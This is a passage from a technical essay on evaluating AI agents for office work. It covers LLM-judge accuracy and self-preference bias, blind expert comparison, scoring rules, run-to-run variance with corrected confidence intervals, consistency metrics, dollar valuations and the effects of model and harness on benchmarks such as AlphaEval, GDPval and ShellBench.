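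However, 1,000 decisions from 20 tasks are weaker evidence than 1,000 unrelated decisions, because a judge that misunderstands one task can get many of its criteria wrong. It's also unclear which tasks were sampled. Lu and colleagues describe them as LLM-judged tasks from all six domains, but elsewhere they list matching against reference answers as the only grading method for human resources. The judge agrees more with the lenient expert, which suggests that it is lenient too. Counting its wrong passes and wrong fails would show whether it is. Companies need those counts anyway, because accepting a bad report usually does more harm than rejecting a good one.

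DeliverBench's judge matched experts on 446 of 478 decisions (93.3%), but this is not clear evidence that it is better than AlphaEval's judge. The experts checked only the final deliverables of one system, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, on three of the 11 projects. DeliverBench reports neither kappa nor pass rates. If the judge and the experts each passed 85% of the criteria, kappa would be about 0.74, in the same range as AlphaEval's.

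The judge and the one system that the experts checked also both run GPT-5.6 models in Codex. Because the experts checked no other system, their results can't show whether the judge grades related and unrelated systems equally accurately or is more lenient toward one group.

### Does the judge favour its own model?

AlphaEval has a similar conflict of interest. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, is also the model in the three highest-scoring of the 14 configurations. The validation study can't rule out favouritism, because Lu and colleagues pooled the results for its five configurations. Each configuration accounts for about 200 decisions. If 20 of the 50 decisions where the judge stood alone were wrong passes for one configuration, they would raise its pass rate on the criteria by ten percentage points without changing the overall agreement.

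Experiments show that this risk is real. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own work and one another's. In one experiment, the judges read programs and predicted whether each would pass certain software tests. The correct answers came from running the tests, so they did not depend on anyone's taste.

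They looked only at tests that a program had failed and calculated how often a judge wrongly marked them as passed. The measure of self-preference is the judge's error rate on its own programs divided by its error rate on those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its decisions correct, and also had the highest ratio, about 20. A high average can therefore hide strong favouritism. (The ratio sounds more dramatic than its effect on scores, since GPT-5 made few errors of any kind.)

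A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing programs that were about equally difficult to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three difficulty groups where they could measure it, so difficulty explains only part of it.

The test of subjective work used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people. After adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than the majority vote of five judges did, which is enough to change the order of closely matched models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older relative of AlphaEval's judge, had a ratio of 1.8 on the programming test and about 1 on the other two benchmarks. Self-preference varies with the model and the task, so no standard correction would suit all published scores.

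AlphaEval's results allow a rough check of whether the LLM judge favours Claude. Three of AlphaEval's harnesses ran both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On average, Claude led by 11.2 points in the three domains where the judge does much of the grading, and by 13.6 points in the three where programs do most of it. If favouritism explained Claude's lead, the lead should be larger in the domains that rely more on the judge. The domains require different skills, so the judge may still have added a few points, but Claude would probably have come first even with a neutral judge.

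### Tone, formatting and length

Judges also react to how work looks and sounds. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* summarises research in which LLM judges rewarded a confident tone even when the content was wrong. This matters for agents because a report that discloses a gap in the data can be more useful than one that hides it. A rubric can counteract the bias by giving credit for identifying the specific gap.

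Length is harder to separate from quality, since a longer report may contain more substance. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to output length. A builder can test a judge for length bias by padding an accurate short report with repetition and grading both versions, and for formatting bias by grading plain and polished versions of identical content. If the padded or polished version passes more of the criteria unrelated to presentation, the judge is biased.

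A judge can also overlook evidence in long deliverables. Agents in AlphaEval wrote investment reports that put a market at $50 billion in one section and at $80 billion two pages later. Each section looks fine on its own, so a judge may miss the contradiction. Having the judge list every figure with its page number and then compare them should help. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report the judge's accuracy by length of deliverable, so their averages may overstate its accuracy on the longest ones. A team can check this by including plenty of long outputs in the sample that its experts review.

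### How well the remedies work

Builders often hide model names from the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, suggests that this barely helps. Judges apparently favor the kind of answer they would write themselves, even without seeing a name. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and when the researchers revealed the names, this bias fell by about 8%.

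| Remedy | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Hide model names | Almost no effect on self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* |
| Grade each output separately instead of comparing two | Much less self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests, but still some |
| Take a majority vote of judges from several companies | Equal or better accuracy and less self-preference, though some remains |
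| Drop criteria on which judges often disagree | Less self-preference, at the risk of losing important criteria |
| Let the judge reason for longer | No reduction in self-preference on the benchmark where Pombal and colleagues tried it |
| Show two outputs in both orders | Addresses the tendency to prefer the first or second, but not self-preference |

The studies seem to disagree about whether rubrics reduce bias. In the medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias, whereas Pombal and colleagues found much less bias when judges used rubrics than when they compared two outputs. But their rubric judges saw one output at a time, while the medical study measured how judges ranked answers, with or without a rubric. Perhaps judging each output separately reduces the bias, and the rubric itself has little effect.

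On HealthBench, LLM judges were especially prone to self-preference when grading negative criteria, which deduct points when marked as met. A test builder could therefore phrase a criterion as "Every figure in the summary matches the workbook" instead of "The summary contains a wrong figure", and reserve penalties for the few failures that need them.

For most teams that can afford it, a panel of three good judges from different companies is the best protection against bias. The quality of the judges reduced bias more than their variety did, so adding a weak model for variety makes little sense. A team with one judge should choose it from a company whose models it isn't testing. In either case, experts should check the judge's decisions on every system in the comparison, and the team should count wrong passes separately for each system.

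### Blind comparison by experts: GDPval

Experts can also compare deliverables without a rubric. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses this as its main grading method. A professional from the relevant occupation receives the request, the input files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, one of them by a human expert, then ranks the deliverables and explains the choice. The headline score is the share of a model's deliverables that graders judged as good as or better than the human's.

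Comparing deliverables this way lets experts judge each one as a whole, instead of scoring separate criteria as they would with a rubric. It is also slow, because a comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model produced three deliverables for each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 2,000 hours of expert time if experts made each comparison separately.

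Agreement between experts was 71%. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as 50% agreement. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 84.7% agreement between AlphaEval's experts, who answered narrow yes-or-no questions. Two people who picked winners by flipping coins would agree half of the time, so at 71%, professionals differ considerably about which work is better, and each deliverable needs several graders.

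The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed such clues from file names but did not edit the text, so some graders may have guessed which model wrote it.

Presentation influenced the experts too. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results and did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully and look at the rendered pages, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also covered correctness, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. Clients also care whether slides are readable, so rewarding presentation is a bias only if it outweighs errors in the numbers.

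#### The automated grader

OpenAI also built a cheaper grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for the outputs of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits the evidence on self-preference. The grader also can't grade 12 of the 220 tasks properly, for example because it has no internet access and can only run Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't regard the grader as a full substitute.

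Other groups have graded GDPval with different judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with identities hidden and the order of the deliverables balanced. In a comparison with two other small models, any two of the three judges agreed in 72% to 77% of cases, so the choice of judge could easily decide a close contest.

#### Results so far

In the original October 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts, the best result at the time. OpenAI later announced about 70% for GPT-5.2, according to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark*.

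Recent results mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It compares models with one another and calculates Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. In early June 2026, the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 and GPT-5.5 second with 1769. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of 121 points means Claude's work would win about two comparisons in three. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis has revised the test. *WorkFactory* (2026), which trains small models for office work, uses version 2.1, whose judge is a language model instructed to examine each submission separately, cite evidence for its choice and not guess which system wrote what.

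An Elo rating shows which model does better work, but not whether the work is good enough to use. A win over a human expert doesn't fully answer that question either, because the expert's work may be unusually weak, or both deliverables may contain a serious error. A company can use blind comparison to choose between two models, but it needs a rubric with minimum requirements to decide whether it can send an agent's reports to clients.

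### Choosing and combining methods

Most deliverables have requirements of several kinds, so one grading method is rarely enough. Lu and colleagues count an average of 2.8 types of grading per AlphaEval task, from 2.0 in human resources to 3.8 in procurement. This average is a little high because they count a rubric and the LLM judge that applies it as two types. Their totals for each type also add up to only about 2.5 per task. Still, it is right to choose a method for each requirement instead of one for the whole task.

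| Requirement | Grader | What experts do |
|---|---|---|
| An exact value, date or file format | Program | Confirm the reference answer |
| A point or argument that the text must contain | LLM judge with a yes-or-no criterion | Check a sample |
| Facts that must agree across files, or formulas that must work | Agent judge, with programs for known figures | Check a sample |
| Usefulness, style or persuasiveness as a whole | Human experts | Grade it themselves, preferably blind |

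A team can build its mix in five steps:

1. Show experts several real outputs, some good and some bad, and ask why they would accept or reject each one. Turn their reasons into requirements.
2. Give each requirement to the cheapest grader that can decide it reliably. If a program can check something, don't use a language model for it.
3. Have two experts grade a sample without seeing the judge's decisions. Include outputs from every system, and long as well as short ones.
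4. Look at the disagreements. If the experts disagree with each other, the criterion is probably vague, and the team should rewrite it or settle whose standard counts. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, try a better judge or leave the criterion to people.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge, the rubric or the experts' standards change.

AlphaEval's largest finance task shows how the methods can be combined. The agent reads a startup's business plan and writes a report on its market, using an eight-section template. A program can confirm that all eight sections are there and that the share of the market the company could win isn't larger than the whole market. An LLM judge can decide whether each required competitor case study explains how that competitor sells its product. An agent judge can trace the revenue figures back to the business plan and look for contradictions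 between sections. An investor should judge whether the report would help somebody decide about an investment, and might do so by comparing ten of the agent's reports with ten by the firm's analysts, without knowing which are which.

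## Turning grades into a score and stating its uncertainty

Once every output has its grades, the builder has to combine them, and the method can decide which agent comes first. Lu and colleagues calculate AlphaEval's scores in three steps. Within a task, the grading program typically adds up the results of its checks:

s_task = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_K e_K

Each e is the result of one kind of check, from 0 to 1. Each w is the weight that experts gave that check, and the weights add up to 1. The domain score is the average of the task scores, multiplied by 100:

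S_domain = 100 × (sum of the task scores) / (number of tasks)

The overall score is the average of the six domain scores:

S_overall = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅ + S₆) / 6

The best configuration, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 35.91 in human resources, 70.35 in finance, 83.35 in procurement, 70.95 in software engineering, 50.06 in healthcare and 75.82 in technology research. The unweighted average of these six scores is 64.41, the published top score.

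The six domains count equally but have different numbers of tasks. Human resources has 11 and procurement has 23, so one human resources task affects the overall score about twice as much as one procurement task. If all 94 tasks counted equally, the best configuration would score 66.8. Lu and colleagues weighted the domains equally because they think an agent ready for production should be competent in all of them. That makes sense for a general benchmark, but few companies need all six. A company can get a more useful average by weighting the domain scores by its own mix of work.

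### Partial credit, pass marks and fatal conditions

A weighted sum gives an output partial credit for the requirements it meets. A builder can instead count the outputs that reach a pass mark, or give a score of zero to any output that contains a fatal error. Suppose two agents each write four reports, and agent A's best report recommends an investment that the client is legally barred from making.

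| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 95 (fatal error) | 85 |
| Report 2 | 90 | 80 |
| Report 3 | 75 | 70 |
| Report 4 | 60 | 45 |
| Average with partial credit | 80 | 70 |
| Reports scoring at least 80 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average if a fatal error scores zero | 56 | 70 |

Agent A wins with partial credit, the agents tie on the pass mark, and agent B wins once the fatal error counts.

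Partial credit is most useful for telling weak agents apart. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks. Four of them earned full marks in only 1% to 4% of their runs, so they would have looked almost the same if only full marks counted. With partial credit, they scored between 32% and 40%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

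The case against partial credit is that some mistakes make the rest of the work worthless. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional judgement, gives the example of a financial model with the wrong discount rate, which does harm no matter how well the analyst writes it up. Its graders therefore give zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. An answer that meets all the mandatory criteria gets at least 0.40, and optional criteria can raise the score to 1.

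The strictest rule requires an output to meet every criterion. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, ranks models this way, with about 11 criteria per task. If a model met each of 11 criteria 95% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would pass about 57% of the tasks. An agent that gets nearly everything right can therefore have a low strict score, and readers need the partial score as well to see this.

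Many benchmarks combine the rules. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, failing an essential requirement caps the score, for example at 60%, and breaking a condition such as "leave the project's own tests alone" sets it to zero. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as passed only if the agent scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every part. Because of the second condition, an excellent itinerary can't make up for a useless budget.

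For most teams, partial credit is the best guide during development, because it shows small improvements. A pass mark that the company's experts have agreed on is more informative for deciding whether to use the agent. Fatal conditions should be few, and the team should report how often they occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety violations out of its overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

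### Variation between runs

Agents make different choices each time they run, so the same configuration gets different scores on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. If a developer tests each version only once, a two-point improvement may be due to chance alone.

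Lu and colleagues ran their best configuration three times. Its overall score had a mean of 64.41 and a standard deviation of 1.83, and they report a "95% CI" of 62.58 to 66.24. That is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, which is not a 95% confidence interval. The usual formula for n runs with standard deviation s is

mean ± t × s / √n

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs, which is large because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The margin of error is 4.30 × 1.83 / √3, or about 4.5, so the interval should run from 59.9 to 69.0.

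With the corrected interval, AlphaEval doesn't show that Claude Code is better than Cursor or GitHub Copilot. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.85 in Cursor and 61.31 in GitHub Copilot, both outside the published interval but inside the corrected one. Its score of 53.45 in Codex is outside both intervals. The Codex score seems to come from a single run, so a fair comparison should also allow for luck in that score. If Codex varies as much as Claude Code, the 11-point gap between them is still convincing, because it exceeds the required difference of about 9 points.

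The published interval for Claude Code's procurement score is even more misleading. It ends at 88.07, and Cursor and GitHub Copilot both scored 88.09, so a reader might conclude that they are better at procurement than Claude Code. The correct formula gives an interval of 83.35 ± 11.7, which includes their scores. Most procurement tasks are pass or fail, and a single task is worth 4.3 points of the domain score, so the standard deviation of 4.72 is about as large as the change in score when one task passes instead of failing.

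More runs narrow the interval quickly at first. With the same standard deviation, five runs would give ±2.3 and ten ±1.3. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which estimates beforehand how many runs a team needs to detect a difference of a given size. A team would need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.6 points, the difference between Claude Code and Cursor. At 14 minutes per task, one run of AlphaEval takes about 22 hours of agent time, though a team can run many tasks in parallel.

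### Uncertainty from the choice of tasks

Repeated runs only show how much the score varies from run to run on the benchmark's tasks. A company wants to know how the agent will do on similar work outside the benchmark, and a different set of tasks would have given a different score. If task scores within each AlphaEval domain had a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of tasks would add an uncertainty of about ±6 points to the overall score, even if the agent did the same thing in every run.

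Running each task many times can't remove this uncertainty, but it can make it look smaller if every attempt is counted as an independent result. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business workflows, such as refunds and insurance claims. Treating Claude Opus 5's 10,140 attempts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. They repeatedly draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats and keeping all 20 attempts for each task, and recalculate the score each time. This gives a standard error of 1.9 points, about four times as large.

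Comparing agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because a hard task lowers both scores and so has little effect on the difference. Even so, Vrdoljak and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between their two best models, which scored 67.3% and 63.7% over five runs on each of 100 tasks. A benchmark with 94 tasks can distinguish good configurations from mediocre ones, but will rarely distinguish configurations that perform about equally well.

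#### When more tasks help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examine how much different additions to an evaluation would improve it. They use generalisability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by source. For ranking models, their measure of reliability is

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_task/n_tasks + V_harness/n_harnesses + V_rest/(n_tasks × n_harnesses))

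V_model is the variance from lasting differences between models. V_task and V_harness measure how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task and from harness to harness. V_rest is the variance from everything else, including luck. A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences between the models.

More tasks shrink only the terms that are divided by the number of tasks. For example, take invented variances of 1 for V_model, 3 for V_task, 1 for V_harness and 3.3 for V_rest:

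| Test of each model | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks in 2 harnesses | 200 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 tasks in 2 harnesses | 2,000 | 0.66 |
| 25 tasks in 8 harnesses | 200 | 0.79 |

Spreading the original 200 runs over more harnesses helps here, but using ten times as many tasks makes little difference. Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

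The answer is different for someone who wants to rank fixed combinations of model and harness, as AlphaEval does. The harness is then part of what the test measures, and reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. What a team should add therefore depends on the claim it wants to make:

| Claim | What to add |
|---|---|
| The new version does better on these tasks | Runs |
| This configuration does better on work of this kind | Tasks |
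| This model is better whatever the harness | Harnesses |
| This harness is better whatever the model | Models |
| This model is better across many kinds of work | Benchmarks or partner companies |

For the broadest claim, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,000, compared with over $47,000 for the full set. By the same logic, adding tasks from a second procurement company would probably improve AlphaEval more than adding another 20 circuit-board tasks from the first.

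Reliability also depends on which agents are compared. A test that separates strong models from weak ones may fail to rank five models of nearly equal strength, so builders should recalculate reliability when the set of agents changes. A reliable ranking doesn't guarantee reliable scores, because an unusually hard set of tasks can lower every agent's score without changing the order.

### Succeeding every time

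An average of 50% can describe an agent that completes the same half of the jobs every time, or one that completes each job half of the time. A company can give the first agent the jobs it handles well and leave the others to its staff, but someone has to check all of the second agent's work.

The usual measure of consistency is the probability of succeeding on all of k attempts at the same task, written pass^k. If an agent has an 80% chance of success and the attempts are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. To estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes, a team can count how many of the possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

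pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten attempts. Of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, only one contains no failure, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The formula is correct on average over many tasks or repetitions, but very noisy for a single task when k is close to n. A team that cares about eight successes in a row needs many more than ten attempts.

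Models with similar average success rates can differ widely in consistency. In the business workflows that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Claude completed 47.5% of the workflows on all 20 attempts, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the workflows at least once but 11% every time. If Claude had a 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular workflows, which makes them easier to plan for.

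*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. This is a practical way to decide which work to hand over, but a few successes are weak evidence that an agent always solves a task. An agent that fails one time in ten will still succeed three times in a row 73% of the time, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. It also found that the agent's score on most tasks was nearly the same in every run, so a team can look for the cause of the variation in a small number of tasks.

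A report scored from 0 to 100 has no natural pass or fail, but a builder can still look at the bad runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a data-collection job in which the data source kept producing errors. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost the same average score, 0.930 and 0.924. In the worst fifth of runs, GPT-5 averaged 0.72 and Haiku 0.80. But GPT-5 scored at least 0.9 in 72% of runs, compared with only 60% for Haiku. Haiku would be the better choice if avoiding very bad results matters most, and GPT-5 if anything below 0.9 is unusable.

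The average is still the better measure if a professional reviews every output, since it shows roughly how often the agent saves work. Consistency matters less if failures are obvious and trying again is easy, as with code that has good tests. It matters most when the agent acts without supervision, because a mistake such as a wrong refund can reach a customer even if the agent is usually right.

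### Scoring in money

Lu and colleagues also convert AlphaEval's scores into dollars. A language model estimated how many hours a professional would need for each task, and experts corrected the estimates. The replacement cost of a task is then

hourly wage × 1.3 × hours

where 1.3 covers benefits such as health insurance in the US. The 94 tasks cost between $154,000 and $231,000 in total, depending on the wage. To value a configuration, Lu and colleagues multiply its score in each domain by the domain's cost and add up the results. The best configuration comes to $110,000–$165,000.

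Software engineering and finance carry about 72% of the total value. Human resources carries just over 1%, although it makes up a sixth of the ordinary score. This changes the ranking only slightly, although Lu and colleagues emphasise the change. The top four configurations stay in the same order, and three pairs of neighbours lower down swap places. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 in Codex scores 53.45 and is worth $86,000–$129,000, while Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code scores 50.78 and is worth $89,000–$133,000. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The advice to choose an agent by the work a company does is sound, but these swaps are weak evidence for it.

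The hours are uncertain too. For software engineering, the experts cut the model's estimate from 2,458 hours to 946, a reduction of 1,512. Yet Lu and colleagues say that all the corrections reduced the total by only 820 hours, from 3,240 to 2,420, and the few upward corrections are far too small to explain the difference. Replacement cost also leaves out the consequences of mistakes. Screening 24 résumés takes a recruiter little more than an hour, but hiring the wrong person can cost a company far more than the recruiter's pay for that time.

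#### Is a report that scores 50 worth half its price?

Multiplying a score by a price assumes that half the points bring half the value. This is reasonable for pass-or-fail tasks, where an average of 50 means that the agent finished half of the jobs. It is doubtful for a single report, whose value depends on how much work remains. If an analyst needs 20 hours to write the report alone, the agent saves

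20 hours − time to check the report − time to repair it

Suppose the report scores 50 because four of its eight sections are good and the others are missing. The analyst might spend two hours checking it and ten hours writing the missing sections, which saves eight hours, or 40% of the work. Suppose instead that it scores 50 because the agent placed the company in the wrong industry, so the market size and the list of competitors are also wrong. The analyst might spend three hours discovering this and then start again. The agent has added three hours to the job, though AlphaEval's method would count it as saving ten.

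*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) multiplies partial scores by labour time or an estimated price, so it makes the same assumption as AlphaEval. *Joules-to-GDP* instead credits an output with its full value if it wins or ties against an expert's work. This avoids giving partial credit to half-finished reports, but it also gives no credit to a report that loses narrowly and needs ten minutes of editing. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) treats scores weighted by task value as measures of performance, not economic return, which is the right way to read AlphaEval's dollar figures.

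A company that wants an estimate in money can measure the savings directly. It could give its analysts 20 of the agent's reports, record how long they take to make each one fit to send, and compare this with the time they need to write similar reports themselves. It can then subtract the cost of running the agent from the value of the time saved and compare the result with the price of a licence.

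## Deciding whether to test the model or the whole product

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 on AlphaEval in Claude Code and 53 in Codex. A company choosing between those two products can use the scores as they are. It is harder to show that Opus is better than another model, because the harness also affects each score, and published studies disagree widely about how much.

### What a harness decides

A language model only takes in a prompt and produces a response. The harness does everything else, and Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide its work into six jobs. For an agent that writes an investment report, the harness decides:

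- how the model sees each file, for example whether a table arrives as plain text or as a picture of the page
- which instructions, notes and earlier steps to keep once the work no longer fits into one prompt
- when to call the model again, when to retry a failed step and when to stop
- which tools the model can use, and how it has to phrase a request to use one
- where to keep files and notes between steps
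- which actions need permission, and whether anything checks the report before the agent hands it in

A mistake in any of these jobs lowers the score just as a mistake by the model would. If the harness cuts off a business plan after 20 pages, the agent will miss the revenue forecast on page 25 no matter which model it runs. The score therefore applies to the whole configuration, including the model and the harness.

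Meta's tests on Harvest show how the parts of a harness affect each other. Jha and colleagues compared a basic harness with an advanced one that has about three times as many tools, including code navigation and a search of the company's internal knowledge. The advanced harness solved more tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, file searches made up 31% of tool calls in the basic harness and 13% in the advanced one.

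The context files describing Meta's coding conventions helped only in the basic harness, partly by pointing the agent to test runners and other tools it otherwise never used. Runs with the files took about 32% longer, so a team with better search tools might get slower runs without better results.

### AlphaEval's 14 configurations

Lu and colleagues conclude from AlphaEval that the choice of harness matters as much as the choice of model. These are the overall scores, with a dash for each pairing they didn't test:

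| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 53.45 | 61.31 | 61.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.78 | – | 49.92 | – |
| GLM-5 | 48.70 | 49.85 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.90 | 43.09 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.89 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | 47.59 | 54.91 | – |

Their evidence is the first and last rows. Across harnesses, Opus's scores vary by 11 points and GPT-5.2's by 15, but those of Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each vary by only about one. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is 25 points within Claude Code, 10 within Codex and 11 within GitHub Copilot. Claude Code ran six models, and six scores tend to spread out more than two or three, but the claim still fits only two of the five models that ran in more than one harness.

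A small change in the overall score can hide larger changes in individual domains. Kimi scored 20 in human resources in Claude Code and 35 in Codex, but it scored lower in Codex in all five other domains. GLM-5 lost about 10 points in procurement and gained about 9 in technology research. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, a company that only does procurement can't conclude from GLM-5's steady average that the harness makes no difference for its work.

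The ten untested pairings make the table easy to misread. Lu and colleagues chose combinations that their partner companies and research teams commonly use, and left out others to save money. They tested Cursor only with Opus, the strongest model, so the Cursor column averages 61.9, compared with 48.0 for Claude Code. When both used Opus, Claude Code scored slightly higher.

The Codex column also mixes two versions of Codex. Opus and GPT-5.2 ran in version 0.111.0, while GLM-5 and Kimi ran in the much older 0.80.0 because of compatibility problems. The steady scores of GLM-5 and Kimi are therefore weak evidence of how they would do in the version that Opus used.

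### Separating the model, the harness and the fit

Two models that both ran in the same two harnesses allow a cleaner comparison. Opus and GPT-5.2 did so in Claude Code and in a single version of Codex:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 53.45 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | 47.59 | 43.5 |
| Average | 51.9 | 50.5 | |

On average, Opus beats GPT-5.2 by 15.4 points and Claude Code beats Codex by 1.4. Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 is 24.9 points in Claude Code and 5.9 in Codex. The two leads would be equal if each harness added the same number of points to every model. The difference of 19.1 points measures fit, which statisticians call an interaction: how much better or worse a particular pairing does than the model's and the harness's averages would predict.

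The 19.1 isn't directly comparable with the 15.4, because it is a difference between two gaps. To put everything on one scale, halve it and then square all three numbers:

15.4² : 1.4² : (19.1 / 2)² ≈ 237 : 2 : 91

The model accounts for 72% of the variance among the four scores, the fit between model and harness for 28%, and the harness alone for less than 1%. So the harness matters here almost entirely through how well it suits the model. The effect of fit is unlikely to be luck. If all four configurations vary from run to run as much as Opus did in Claude Code, a difference of more than about 14 points would be convincing.

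On finance tasks, which model scores higher depends on the harness. Opus leads GPT-5.2 by 70 to 39 in Claude Code but trails it by 46 to 63 in Codex. The interaction between model and harness accounts for 91% of the variance among these four scores. Opus also graded most of these tasks, but bias towards its own work can't explain the reversal, since it would have raised Opus's scores in both harnesses.

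GPT-5.2 scored highest in GitHub Copilot, 7 points above its score in OpenAI's own Codex. Opus scored nearly as well in Copilot and Cursor as in Claude Code. Companies tuning their harnesses for their own models may therefore be only part of the reason scores differ between harnesses.

### ShellBench: similar averages, different winners

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger grid of models and harnesses than AlphaEval, and its results seem at first to contradict AlphaEval's. It tests agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical workspace contains 188 files, and an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. Koc's announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026), describes 53,100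 runs with 12 models in five harnesses. A December revision extended this to 84,600 runs with 19 models.

Average scores differed little between harnesses, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2% in November (for the 11 models tested in all five harnesses) and from 42.2% to 44.7% in December (for 18 models). They differed much more between models, from 18.8% to 62.5%. From these averages alone, the choice of harness would seem to matter little.

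The individual pairings look different:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 38.1 | 49.4 |
| Average of 18 models | 44.7 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 42.2 |

Muse Wonder Full scores 18 points lower with Claude Code than with Pi. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness is 8.3 points. The harness averages stay close because each harness suits some models and not others, and these effects largely cancel out. The same thing happened in AlphaEval, where the two harness averages differed by only 1.4 points.

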